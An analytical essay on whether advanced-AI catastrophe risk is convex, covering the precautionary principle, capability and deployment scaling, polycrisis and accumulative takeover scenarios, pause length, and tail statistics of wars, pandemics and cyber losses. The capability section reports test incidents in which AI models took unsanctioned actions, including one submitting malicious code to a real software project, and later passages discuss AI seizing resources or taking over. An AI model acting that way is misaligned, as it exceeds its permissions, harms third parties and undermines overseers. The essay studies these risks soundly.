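Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticises people who go from "we cannot know" to "it will be fine". One of his readers says their mistake is the default they choose, which is to assume that the risk is zero until somebody convinces them otherwise. They could instead assume that AI is risky until somebody convinces them that it's safe. This second default may be a wise rule for action, but it makes the opposite mistake as a belief about the world, because ignorance is no better evidence for disaster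 than for safety, and is no evidence for a particular harm function.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* proposes a rule for action. The rule forbids actions suspected of risking severe, widespread harm unless there is scientific near-certainty that they are safe, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. Taleb's illustration for Ferriss is a glass of water offered with the assurance that there is "no evidence that it's poisonous". Most people would refuse to drink it without needing a view on whether the harm from poison is convex in the dose.

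In the interview with Walker, Taleb also argues that people should assume heavy tails unless they understand the process well enough to rule them out, as biology rules out a person 500 kilometres tall. His reason is that a large deviation can always refute a thin-tailed model, but neither a quiet period nor a disaster can surprise someone who assumes heavy tails. This default is sensible protection against surprises. But if no observation can count against heavy tails, none can support them either, and being unable to rule them out doesn't show that the tails are heavy. The argument also doesn't apply to convexity, since a loss can have a heavy tail under a linear harm function.

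Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, takes ignorance as a reason to discount forecasts of AI catastrophe. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports the figures she discusses. Nine expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In a study that included 89 "superforecasters", people with better-than-average forecasting records, the estimated chance was 2.1% for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century and 0.38% for extinction. Véliz concludes that the forecasts are "all over the place because we are clueless", and so reveal little about the world.

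Some of that spread comes from differences in the dates and death tolls the questions use. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth. That is hard to reconcile with cluelessness, because it favours a low probability over a high one. Talking Points Memo is more consistent, arguing that nobody has a framework for putting numbers on the risk of extinction from AI, but also that critics of the industry are too quick to dismiss the warnings as a scare tactic.

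### Why the hardest risks to analyse cause the most concern

The researcher Ben Garfinkel observed on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who study existential risks tend to worry more about risks that are harder to analyse. Climate researchers have tested models and evidence from past temperature changes. Researchers on misaligned AI, he wrote, had analogies, abstract arguments, the behaviour of game-playing programs and a single precedent, the evolution of human intelligence. They now have far more capable systems to study, but still none of the kind they fear most.

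Garfinkel doesn't consider the pattern irrational. Suppose that people give each new risk a 10% chance of being a real threat to survival, and that thorough study would show whether it is one. Study would then lower the estimate to almost zero for nine risks in ten and confirm the tenth. If researchers can't settle the question for some risk, its estimate should stay at 10%. Such a risk can therefore deserve more concern than most risks they have analysed, even though a clear answer would probably lower the estimate.

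Garfinkel's argument depends on the probability you start from. Some people seem to start near 50% and ask what evidence there is that AI won't kill everyone, while he starts low and wants evidence before raising his estimate. He admits that it isn't clear how to choose between these starting points. Neither has any bearing on convexity, because a 10% chance of catastrophe is compatible with harm that accelerates smoothly, jumps at a threshold, or rises in a straight line to a very high level.

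James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, explains the same pattern psychologically. He told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, so they wrongly see flying as more dangerous than driving. The two explanations are hard to separate for AI. Crash statistics show that the fear of flying is exaggerated, but no comparable statistics exist for AI that nobody has built.

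### Is AGI a black swan?

In online discussions of AI safety, some people call AGI a black swan but disagree about how to prepare for it. Taleb's general advice is to build systems that can withstand surprises instead of trying to predict them. Critics reply that this won't work for AGI, presumably because a society can't learn from a shock that destroys it. They would rather imagine many scenarios to make unknown dangers known. One participant suggests listing what would make a situation dangerous, such as software that forms goals nobody understands, runs in many places with no single off switch, and can acquire more computing power.

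AGI fits Taleb's own definition of a black swan poorly. A black swan falls outside what an observer can expect, but people have been publishing probabilities for an AI catastrophe for years. A particular route to disaster could still surprise everyone. The scenario list is more useful than the label for judging convexity, because each ingredient suggests a harm function that researchers could examine. For example, they could ask how much longer it takes to shut down a program as the number of machines running it grows. But a list can't cover the interactions that nobody has thought of, and those are the reason to worry about convexity.

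Others in these discussions reject both approaches because they hold that nobody can deduce the risks of AGI from abstract principles. They think researchers should study AI as a complex intervention, a term health researchers use for a treatment with many interacting parts. A study would measure how far a system acts as its designers intended, whether it produces the outcomes people want and whether users accept it. This would provide data on interactions in place of assumptions, and it is the best way to find out whether today's systems amplify or damp one another's errors. But researchers can only measure AI that exists. If harm starts to rise sharply at a level of capability that no system has reached, even careful measurements below that level could show it rising in a straight line.

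### What Taleb has said about AI

Taleb has not applied these arguments to AI catastrophe. When Walker asked him about it, in a conversation that seems to date from 2024, he said he had "problems with discussing AI in terms of precaution". He saw no reason to think AI would reproduce itself, "given a robot cannot climb stairs", and called a takeover by a colony of robots a stretch of the imagination. He added that people could shut down their computers and that "we have bigger problems to worry about".

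Walker replied that most people who worry about AI don't regard robotics as the obstacle. Their concern is that AI might automate AI research, improve itself and then solve problems such as robotics. Taleb answered, "Okay, then let's see if it can do that." If it could, he said, that would be the time to worry and impose constraints, because "you can't put constraints ahead of time on research". Later in the interview he asked to be told once AI "starts multiplying".

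This fits part of his published view. His precautionary principle covers only harms that can spread, so he exempts nuclear power, arguing that an accident at a small reactor in California wouldn't affect Bogotá. For AI, he is waiting for evidence that its harms spread.

It fits less well with his advice on pandemics, where he told Ferriss, "If you must panic, panic early", or with his default of assuming heavy tails when the process is unknown. His factual premises were also weak. Walking robots could already climb stairs, and computer worms have been copying themselves between computers since the 1980s. Turning off one computer doesn't stop a program running on thousands of others. A critic could therefore use Taleb's own principles to argue for more caution about AI than he recommends, though he doesn't draw that conclusion himself.

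Taleb's recent warnings about AI are for investors. *Black Swan's Nassim Taleb warns on software bankruptcies, more volatility* (Kniazhevich, 2026) reports that in February he expected some software companies to fail and thought markets were underpricing the risk of a large fall. The Ukrainian-language report *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026) describes how in October he criticised people who buy shares in any company connected with AI, because the pioneers of a new technology rarely end up with the profits.

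## What is supposed to be convex in the case of advanced AI?

The claim that AGI risk is convex is incomplete without specifying the stressor, the quantity whose increase is supposed to make harm accelerate. Writers on AI refer to at least four such quantities. Three could cause harm: the capability of AI models, the scale of their deployment, and the number of AI-related problems that a society faces at once. The fourth is the length of a pause in AI development, which supporters of a pause expect to reduce harm. Harm may accelerate as one of these quantities increases and level off as another does.

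### Capability

Many dangerous tasks consist of steps that must all succeed. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and a model completes each one with probability q, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the attack is q^10, which is 11% when q is 0.8, 35% when q is 0.9 and 90% when q is 0.99. A model that is slightly better at every step can therefore be far better at the whole attack. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group of partners in April 2026, seems to fit this pattern. It was about as good as other recent models at individual hacking tasks but better at chaining them into long attacks.

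The acceleration has to stop, because no step can succeed more than 100% of the time. Suppose the chance q that each step succeeds rises with capability c along the S-curve q = 1/(1 + e^(−c)). The chance of completing all k steps accelerates until q reaches k/(k + 1), then rises more slowly. For a ten-step attack, the slowdown begins when each step succeeds 91% of the time and the whole attack 39% of the time. For a single-step task, both figures are 50%. A longer task becomes feasible at a higher level of capability, but the transition is faster.

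Defenders may also lower the curve. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tests in which the model's performance was still improving at a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model processes. But the test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the model may fail against well-defended systems. If defenders stopped a tenth of the attempts at each step, the chance of completing ten steps would fall by about two thirds. Tests without defenders can also make the curve look flatter than it is. Once every leading model can break into the test network, scores stop rising, even if the damage these models could do to a real target is still growing.

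Some feared catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control, also require a model to do things that nobody asked for. Expected harm then depends on how much damage a model could do and how often it misbehaves, and more capable models need not misbehave more often. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) examined a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, and found that newer Claude models attacked less often in replays of the scenario. When Anthropic recreated another incident involving Mythos 5, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the simulated runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If those rates carried over to real use, the newer models would have to be capable of about 2.7 times as much damage as Mythos 5 to cause the same expected harm.

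Anthropic is cautious about carrying them over, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. OpenAI's models also moved in the opposite direction. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The rate depends on the situation as well as the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 original test runs. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic restarted the worst run from a particular point, the model launched the attack 83% of the time. Three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. With so few models and such different rates, nobody can yet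 draw a curve of misbehaviour against capability.

Capability also has no natural unit, and as with earthquakes, the choice of unit changes the curve. If the damage from automated attacks were proportional to the computing power behind them, harm would be linear in computing power but steeply convex on the logarithmic scale often used in charts of AI progress. A useful test would use a unit that people can control, such as the token budget, and measure how often models complete whole attacks on defended networks at three or more budgets. The detection test for convexity would then apply directly. Researchers would still need to measure how often the same models misbehave in a range of situations and estimate how much damage a completed attack would do.

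### Scale of deployment

Firms that rely on the same AI model are more likely to fail together, but the average number of failures stays the same if each firm's own risk is unchanged. If each failure also does a fixed amount of damage, sharing a model doesn't make expected harm convex in the number of firms.

Sharing a model matters more if simultaneous failures cost more than separate ones, for example because customers of one failed bank can't move to another that has also failed. Suppose that each firm has a 1% chance of a serious model failure in a given year, and that k failures in the same year cost k². With unrelated models, the expected annual cost is 0.11 for ten firms, 0.24 for 20, about 2 for 100 and about 6 for 200, so it grows almost in proportion to the number of firms at first and faster later. With a shared model that fails everywhere at once, the expected costs are 1, 4,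 100 and 400. The cost quadruples each time the number of firms doubles, and at 100 firms it is about 50 times as high as with unrelated models. The convexity comes from the cost of simultaneous failures, and the shared model makes all the firms fail together.

Buying from different developers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On a harder set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. One model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the test, and they gave the same answer on more than 99% of those questions. Kim and colleagues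 know of no public link between the two models.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for shared developers and designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions whose answers were already known, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods and designs as causes. Some forecasts may also reflect answers that leaked into the training data, which would distort the comparison.

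These agreement rates overstate the problem if some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, since unrelated models would then often pick it too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" always depends on a baseline for independence and on the models and questions chosen. The baseline matters for predicting whether a firm would be safer if it switched models, but not for estimating total harm, which depends on how often many firms fail together, whatever the reason.

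Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a different AI model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates. In a second simulation, each firm hired one person and unfilled jobs went to other applicants. When all the firms shared a single model, applicants got jobs that they preferred on average, but the firms got the worst hires of any simulation that used AI. Correlated decisions can therefore shut some people out completely while improving the average outcome for the rest.

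Deployment also increases the number of AI agents that work together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that the number of exchanges in a team grows as the number of agents to the power of 1.724, so doubling the team multiplies the exchanges by about 3.3. If every exchange were equally likely to cause an error, the expected number of errors would be convex in team size. However, with a fixed computing budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little capacity for reasoning, which discourages developers from building larger teams.

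If agents work separately and err independently, the chance that a team makes at least one error is concave in its size, like the failure chance of a system that needs all its components. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies the same formula to teams of AI agents. With a 5% chance of error per agent, a team of ten has a 40% chance of at least one error, or 12% if a central reviewer catches three quarters of the errors. Under this formula, a team of n agents is at most n times as likely to fail as a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that, compared with a single agent, errors were 17.2 times as common in teams of agents that worked separately and 4.4 times as common in teams with a central coordinator. Independent errors could produce the first figure only in a team of at least 18 agents, but the study counted errors in the agents' working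 records, not failed tasks, so the two measures aren't directly comparable.

Errors in teams of cooperating AI agents aren't independent. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) shows that a single planted error can spread through such a team. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) names three conditions that make this more likely: the agents pass work on in ordinary language, they all run on the same model, and none of them keeps track of the overall goal. It adds that the reliability of each agent largely determines how often such cascades begin.

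Better models should therefore start fewer cascades, but they may also be less likely to stop them. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models reached almost total consensus and hardly corrected one another, while small models kept much of their independence. It attributes this to more capable models giving more persuasive reasons, which other agents defer to. Suppose a better model makes half as many initial errors, but each error now leads to 0.9 others on average instead of 0.5. By the cascade formula, the average cascade grows from two errors to ten, so the total number of errors is 2.5 times as large.

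*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI* is a position paper, and its finding may not hold for every kind of team. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists the conditions under which interacting agents amplify or dampen errors as an open question. Researchers could answer it by planting known errors in teams of, for example, five, ten and 20 agents, some running on one model and others on several, and counting how many other agents adopt each error. For firms, regulators would need records of how many users of a model failed at the same time and whether the loss per firm rose with that number. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards could already track how similar different models' errors are, because they test many models on the same questions.

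### Several harms at once

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) considers a future without a sudden AI takeover, in which no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to keep up, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. He argues that AI could still cause many harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, the spread of biological weapons, accidents and unemployment. Together these would be much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and could amount to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

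Two problems can do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms, even if harm is not convex in either one. Suppose total harm is x + y + xy, where x and y are the sizes of the problems. If y stays fixed, harm rises in a straight line with x. If both problems double from 1 to 2, harm rises from 3 to 8. In this example, harm accelerates only when the problems grow together, as they might if wider use of AI drives both.

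The number of harms is a poor choice of stressor because it depends on how people count. Bales acknowledges that someone could count Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's as separate harms, and he divides harms in whatever way is natural and useful. A common cause of the harms, such as how widely a society uses AI, would be easier to measure.

His main mechanism is that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people who can protect themselves may see little reason to act, and disinformation could make it harder to agree on what is wrong.

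This resembles the body that can repair only ten units of damage a day. Suppose a society can handle ten units of trouble a year, and AI causes three problems that each bring three units and reduce this capacity by one. The society could handle any one of these problems alone. Together they bring nine units against a capacity of seven, so two units go unhandled. If each problem brings twice as much trouble and reduces capacity by twice as much, they bring 18 units against a capacity of four, and 14 go unhandled.

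Bales also argues that a society in this condition would be easier for AI to take over. Powerful people might already have given AI systems a lot of control, and the public might be unable to agree on a response. This would lower the threshold on the capability curve at which an AI system could take over.

He claims only that all of this is plausible enough to deserve study, not that it is likely. He also names interactions that would work the other way, but leaves them out because he is studying a scenario in which things go badly. A dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation that also prevents other harms, and governments could use AI to become more capable. Harms can also overlap. If two attacks each disable a random 30% of a country's hospitals, together they disable 51%, not 60%, because some hospitals are hit twice. The case for convexity depends on the loss of capacity outweighing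 both regulation and overlap, and his paper doesn't estimate any of the three.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing resources to pursue its goal. Each gain in resources makes the system better at acquiring more, and nothing in the scenario slows this growth. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In the paper's example, set in 2040 after years of manipulation, surveillance, job losses and insecure devices, a cyberattack on power grids on three continents sets off a financial crash, riots and finally wars.

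In the accumulative account, the harm a shock does depends on how much resilience earlier shocks have used up. Suppose a society starts with a resilience of ten, each shock has size two and lowers resilience by one, and a shock causes collapse if its size exceeds the remaining resilience. The society survives nine shocks and collapses at the tenth, although all ten are identical. If AI's harms work this way, a long record of survived incidents is less reassuring than the survival argument suggests, because each incident made the next more dangerous. But if society fully recovers between shocks, it never collapses. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, so her hypothesis requires damage to accumulate faster than people repair it.

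She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and gives the worldwide disruption caused by COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread everywhere, but not that the damage would be irreversible, because most of the disrupted systems recovered. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting risks, and replies that researchers should monitor critical thresholds and simulate how the risks interact. She doesn't say where the thresholds are, and accepts that researchers don't yet know which warning signs would show that one was close.

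Simulations can only show what follows from the interaction strengths researchers put into them. To measure those strengths, researchers could compare places that suffered two harms at once with places that suffered only one of them. The combined harm is worse than the sum if places that suffered both lost more than the total of the losses from each harm alone. Researchers could also time how long hospitals, power grids and public services take to recover from successive AI-related disruptions. Lengthening recovery times would support the accumulative account, while steady or shortening ones would count against it.

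### The length of a pause

Some people want to pause AI development so that researchers and governments have time to solve the problems it raises. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, discussed online whether each additional year of pause would be worth more or less than the one before. They describe the curve of benefits, which is convex where the curve of harm is concave, and vice versa. If each year is worth more than the last, harm falls faster as the pause gets longer, so harm is concave in the length of the pause. If each year is worth less, as MacAskill expects, harm is convex. A pause of uncertain length would then leave more harm on average than a pause fixed at the average length.

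MacAskill wants to slow the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software. He thinks the value of lengthening this period grows no faster than the logarithm of its length. On a logarithmic curve, stretching it from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from one decade to two, and he considers the first much easier to achieve. He expects the true curve to flatten even faster, because most research has diminishing returns and the benefits reach an upper limit once the problems are completely solved. He adds that even a short delay would keep people from being taken by surprise.

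Dai gives three reasons why returns might rise:

- A very good future may require people to solve several problems, and failing at any one of them could lose most of the value.
- A long pause would give time for human intelligence enhancement, and each enhanced generation could speed up the work as it grew up.
- Humanity might at some point make enough progress to choose a nearly optimal policy on AI, and the last bit of time needed to reach that point would be extremely valuable.

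To illustrate the first reason, he compares the function f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) with its fourth power. Suppose x is the length of the pause in years and f(x) is the chance that people have solved a given problem by the end of it. The chance that it is still unsolved starts at one half and halves every ten years. If there are four such problems and they are solved independently, the chance of solving all of them is f(x)^4.

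| Length of pause | Chance of solving a given problem | Chance of solving all four | Gain over the last ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 6% | – |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% | 25 points |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% | 27 points |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% | 19 points |
| 40 years | 97% | 88% | 11 points |

For a single problem, each year of pause adds less than the one before. For all four problems together, the annual gain rises from about 1.7 percentage points at the start to 2.9 after ten years, then falls to 2.3 after 20. The curve is therefore convex only for the first ten years.

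Let u be the chance that a given problem is still unsolved, so that the chance of solving all N problems is (1 − u)^N. When u shrinks at a constant rate, the second derivative of this expression has the same sign as Nu − 1, so returns to a longer pause rise only while u is above 1/N. With four problems the threshold is 25%, which Dai's example reaches after ten years. With 16 problems, returns would rise for 30 years. With two, they would fall from the start, because each problem already has a 50% chance of being solved. When N is large, the turning point comes when the chance of solving everything is about 37%, close to the figure for a long cyberattack.

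Dai and MacAskill could therefore both be right about different parts of the same curve. Dai thinks that at least one of the problems he lists, such as understanding consciousness well enough to know how to treat AI systems, may take decades to solve. If he is right, returns are more likely to rise at first. In the four-problem example, they would rise for 30 years if the chance that a problem remains unsolved took 30 years to halve instead of ten.

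The example also assumes that the four problems are solved independently and that solving only three is worth nothing. Returns fall from the start if one breakthrough would solve all four, since the chance of solving everything is then f(x), or if each solved problem secures a quarter of the value. Dai says that we could solve most of the problems and still lose most of the value, while MacAskill looks at how much each action improves the expected outcome.

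The choice of curve matters a lot for very short pauses. If an intelligence explosion would otherwise last six months, one extra year gives 36% of the benefit of ten extra years on a logarithmic curve. In Dai's example, the first year gives only 7% of the benefit of the first ten. In a separate discussion, another commenter guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would give about half the benefit of a ten-year pause.

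Dai's other two reasons depend on dates that nobody knows. If people enhanced embryos, the first enhanced generation could contribute only after about two decades, and a shorter pause would gain nothing from it. If the date of the policy threshold is known, the benefit of a pause jumps at that date, which looks like an extreme case of rising returns. But if the threshold is equally likely to come at any time in the next 50 years, each year of pause adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching it, so returns are constant. They would rise only if later dates were more likely than earlier ones.

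Dai's objection doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. He worries that people who work on these problems will become overconfident in their own solutions and make it harder to build agreement on a pause. MacAskill points to ways of making progress without a slowdown, such as building AI tools that help with the problems sooner. Dai answers that people can't yet reliably judge progress on these problems, so AI systems might learn to exploit human judgement instead of solving the problems.

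Nobody can run a trial of a ten-year pause, but researchers could ask experts to list the problems that must be solved for a good outcome and estimate how likely each is to remain unsolved after one, five and 20 years. If the problems are about equally hard, independent and all essential, comparing those estimates with 1/N, where N is the number of problems, would show whether the returns to more time are still rising. The experts would also have to estimate how often solving one problem would solve another, and how much value would survive if people solved only some of them.

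## What do past losses say about the chance of a much larger one?

If losses follow a power law, the chance of an unprecedented loss depends mainly on the tail index α. The chance that a loss above a given size also exceeds 100 times that size is 100^(−α), which is 1% when α is 1, about 5% when α is 0.65 and 0.01% when α is 2. Under this model, giving odds for a disaster 100 times worse than the worst so far implies a value for α.

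Longer extrapolations depend on α even more. Suppose an AI accident had killed 1,000 people. Under a power law, the chance that an accident at least that large would kill 8 billion is 1 in 2,800 if α is 0.5, 1 in 31,000 if α is 0.65, 1 in 8 million if α is 1 and 1 in 64 trillion if α is 2. Nobody has the data to estimate α for AI catastrophes, so researchers look at hazards with longer records.

### Wars

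In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 565 armed conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths. The shape parameter was about 1.5, so α, its reciprocal, was about 0.67. When they scaled each death toll to today's population, α was 0.63.

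Historical death tolls are unreliable. The usual estimate for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million deaths, which could be ten times too high. Cirillo and Taleb therefore removed up to 10% of the large conflicts at random, 100,000 times, and the tail exponent α stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the samples. It rose above 1 only when most of the removed conflicts were among the largest, such as the world wars.

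*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses a shorter but more uniform record, the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Clauset reports a probability density exponent of 1.53, which is one more than the tail index α, so α is 0.53. His model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any 100-year period.

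### Pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average 4.9 million. The paper estimates α at 0.62 from the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. After allowing for the ceiling set by the world's population, it estimates the average toll of these large epidemics at 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the records.

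Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a lognormal distribution fits them equally well. The estimate of α also depends on where the tail is assumed to start. It is 0.34 if the tail starts at 33,000 deaths and rises with higher starting points, as it would for a lognormal. The lognormal improves significantly on the power law except when the analysis is limited to the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths.

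This dispute matters less for moderate extrapolations than for extreme ones. An epidemic that has killed a million people has a 7.5% chance of killing 100 million under Corral's lognormal and a 5.8% chance under a power law with Cirillo and Taleb's index. The chance that it would reach 10 billion deaths, if there were enough people, is 0.13% under the lognormal and 0.34% under the power law.

### Cyber losses

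Losses from cyberattacks and computer failures have similar tails. Chen and Wang cite tail index estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 by the insurance economist Martin Eling and co-authors. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found tail indices below 1 in most business sectors between 2008 and 2020.

The tail may get thinner further out. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 5% of losses exceed $10 million, 1.4% exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. The first two figures imply a tail index of 0.55, and the last two imply 0.92.

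Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tried to get round the shortage of large events by studying smaller ones. They used an AI model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found over 150 events that had each hit at least two organisations. Most were too small to count as what insurers call a cyber catastrophe, or "cat", which is an event that hits many firms at once and causes a large enough total loss. Henderson and colleagues measured each event by its number of victims, weighted by the number of claims that year, and estimated a power-law index of 0.74. A lognormal and a power law with a cut-off fitted slightly better than a plain power law, but not significantly so.

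They then extrapolated from the largest event in their data, the breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit. They expect an event 100 times larger every 206 years on average, with a standard deviation of 621 years across resampled versions of the data. If losses grow in proportion to the number of victims, as they assume, such an event would cost about $200 billion.

The 206-year average understates the risk because Henderson and colleagues averaged waiting times instead of probabilities. If an event is equally likely to have a yearly chance of 1 in 50 or 1 in 500, the two waiting times average 275 years, but the two probabilities average 1.1%, or about 1 in 91. This is Jensen's inequality again, since the waiting time is a convex function of the probability.

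The table shows what each estimate implies for larger losses, if the power law holds that far.

| Losses | Events used | Tail index | Chance that a loss in the tail is over 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflicts, AD 1–2015 | 331 above 25,000 deaths | 0.67 | 4.6% |
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | 51 above 7,061 battle deaths | 0.53 | 8.7% |
| Epidemics, 429 BC–2020 | 25 above 200,000 deaths | 0.62 | 5.8% |
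| Cyber events, 2020–2024 | The largest of over 150, by number of victims | 0.74 | 3.3% |

Chen and Wang also list a tail index of 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. An index below 1 is therefore common among hazards that can spread.

### How many events an estimate needs

Only the events in the tail help estimate α. If k events lie in the tail and follow an exact power law, the standard error of the estimate is about α/√k. For Clauset's 51 wars this gives 0.07, which matches the uncertainty he reports. Reducing the 95% margin of error to a tenth of α takes about 400 tail events. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the largest 1% to 5% of a data set, so 400 tail events would require a data set of 8,000 to 40,000 events.

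The generalized Pareto distribution needs even more data, because researchers have to estimate its scale as well as its shape. For pandemics, the estimated shape parameter is 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, which gives a 95% interval for α of about 0.4 to 1.7. Across that interval, the chance that a large epidemic is over 100 times larger falls from 17% to 0.05%. Even the finding that α is below 1 is uncertain for pandemics, though it is fairly secure for armed conflicts.

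Researchers generally need at least a few hundred events to tell a power law from other candidate distributions, according to standard advice from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman that Runchey cites in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*.

Waiting for the rare event itself takes even longer. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that showing a failure rate to be below ε takes at least 1/ε trials, so a company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to show that its cars crash less than once in that distance. For AI systems, they propose studying weaker versions of the same system, which fail more often. In one experiment, a simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts, but a program trained on the falls of earlier versions took only about 33 attempts to find a starting position that led to a fall. This method works only if the weaker versions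 fail in related ways, and extrapolating from small disasters to large ones requires much the same assumption.

### What the AI incident databases contain

No AI data set comes close to meeting these requirements. Eling's 2026 study, *Understanding AI risk*, draws on four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. The number of reported cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database. At those rates, it doubles every 1.4 to 2.7 years.

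Eling cautions against reading these rates as estimates of losses. More people use AI each year, journalists and lawyers report more of what goes wrong, and the databases have changed what they cover. Cases could double every two years while every loss stayed small, so even a perfect count would not be enough to estimate α, which depends on the relative sizes of losses.

The largest loss tends to grow with the number of cases, by an amount that depends on the tail. If losses follow a power law with an index of 0.65, doubling the number of events multiplies the typical size of the largest loss by about 2.9. If losses are exponential, doubling the number of events adds only about 0.7 times the average loss. The growth rates would therefore be much more worrying if someone had shown that AI losses have a heavy tail.

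Eling also reports that, in the OECD's database, the rate of physical harm is more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. The difference may be due as much to where companies use unsupervised systems as to the effect of oversight.

Estimating α for AI would require several hundred incidents with losses measured in a common unit, and a rule for including them that doesn't change from year to year. A database that records every disaster but few minor failures would make the tail look heavier than it is.

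### Does a precedent set a minimum probability?

Some people who put the risk of extinction from AI at a few per cent seem to reason that, because bad events have happened, an event orders of magnitude worse must have at least a 1% or 5% chance. Brian Chau rejects this in his From the New World essay *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, arguing that probabilities in large systems tend towards 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 coins all land on heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion.

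Chau's less trivial example comes from random networks. As a large network gains links, the chance that some route visits every point exactly once jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 over a narrow range. He also argues that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions ran into diminishing returns long before anything like superintelligence.

Chau is right that a past loss alone doesn't set a minimum chance of a much larger one. A 1% to 5% chance of an event 100 times worse corresponds to a tail index of 1 to 0.65. Many hazards that spread have indices in that range, but for a hazard with an index of 2 the chance would be 0.01%, and for a thin-tailed one it would be far lower.

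His coins, however, are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has replaced all the coins with two-headed ones. The chance of all heads is then at least 1%, however many coins there are. With 40 coins, that 1% chance makes all heads about ten billion times more likely. The shared faults described earlier are common causes of this kind.

The network example has a similar gap between the true probability and a reasonable estimate of it. If the chance of collapse is almost 0 on one side of a threshold and almost 1 on the other, somebody who thinks there is a 2% chance of being on the wrong side should put the chance of collapse at about 2% until they know which side they are on.

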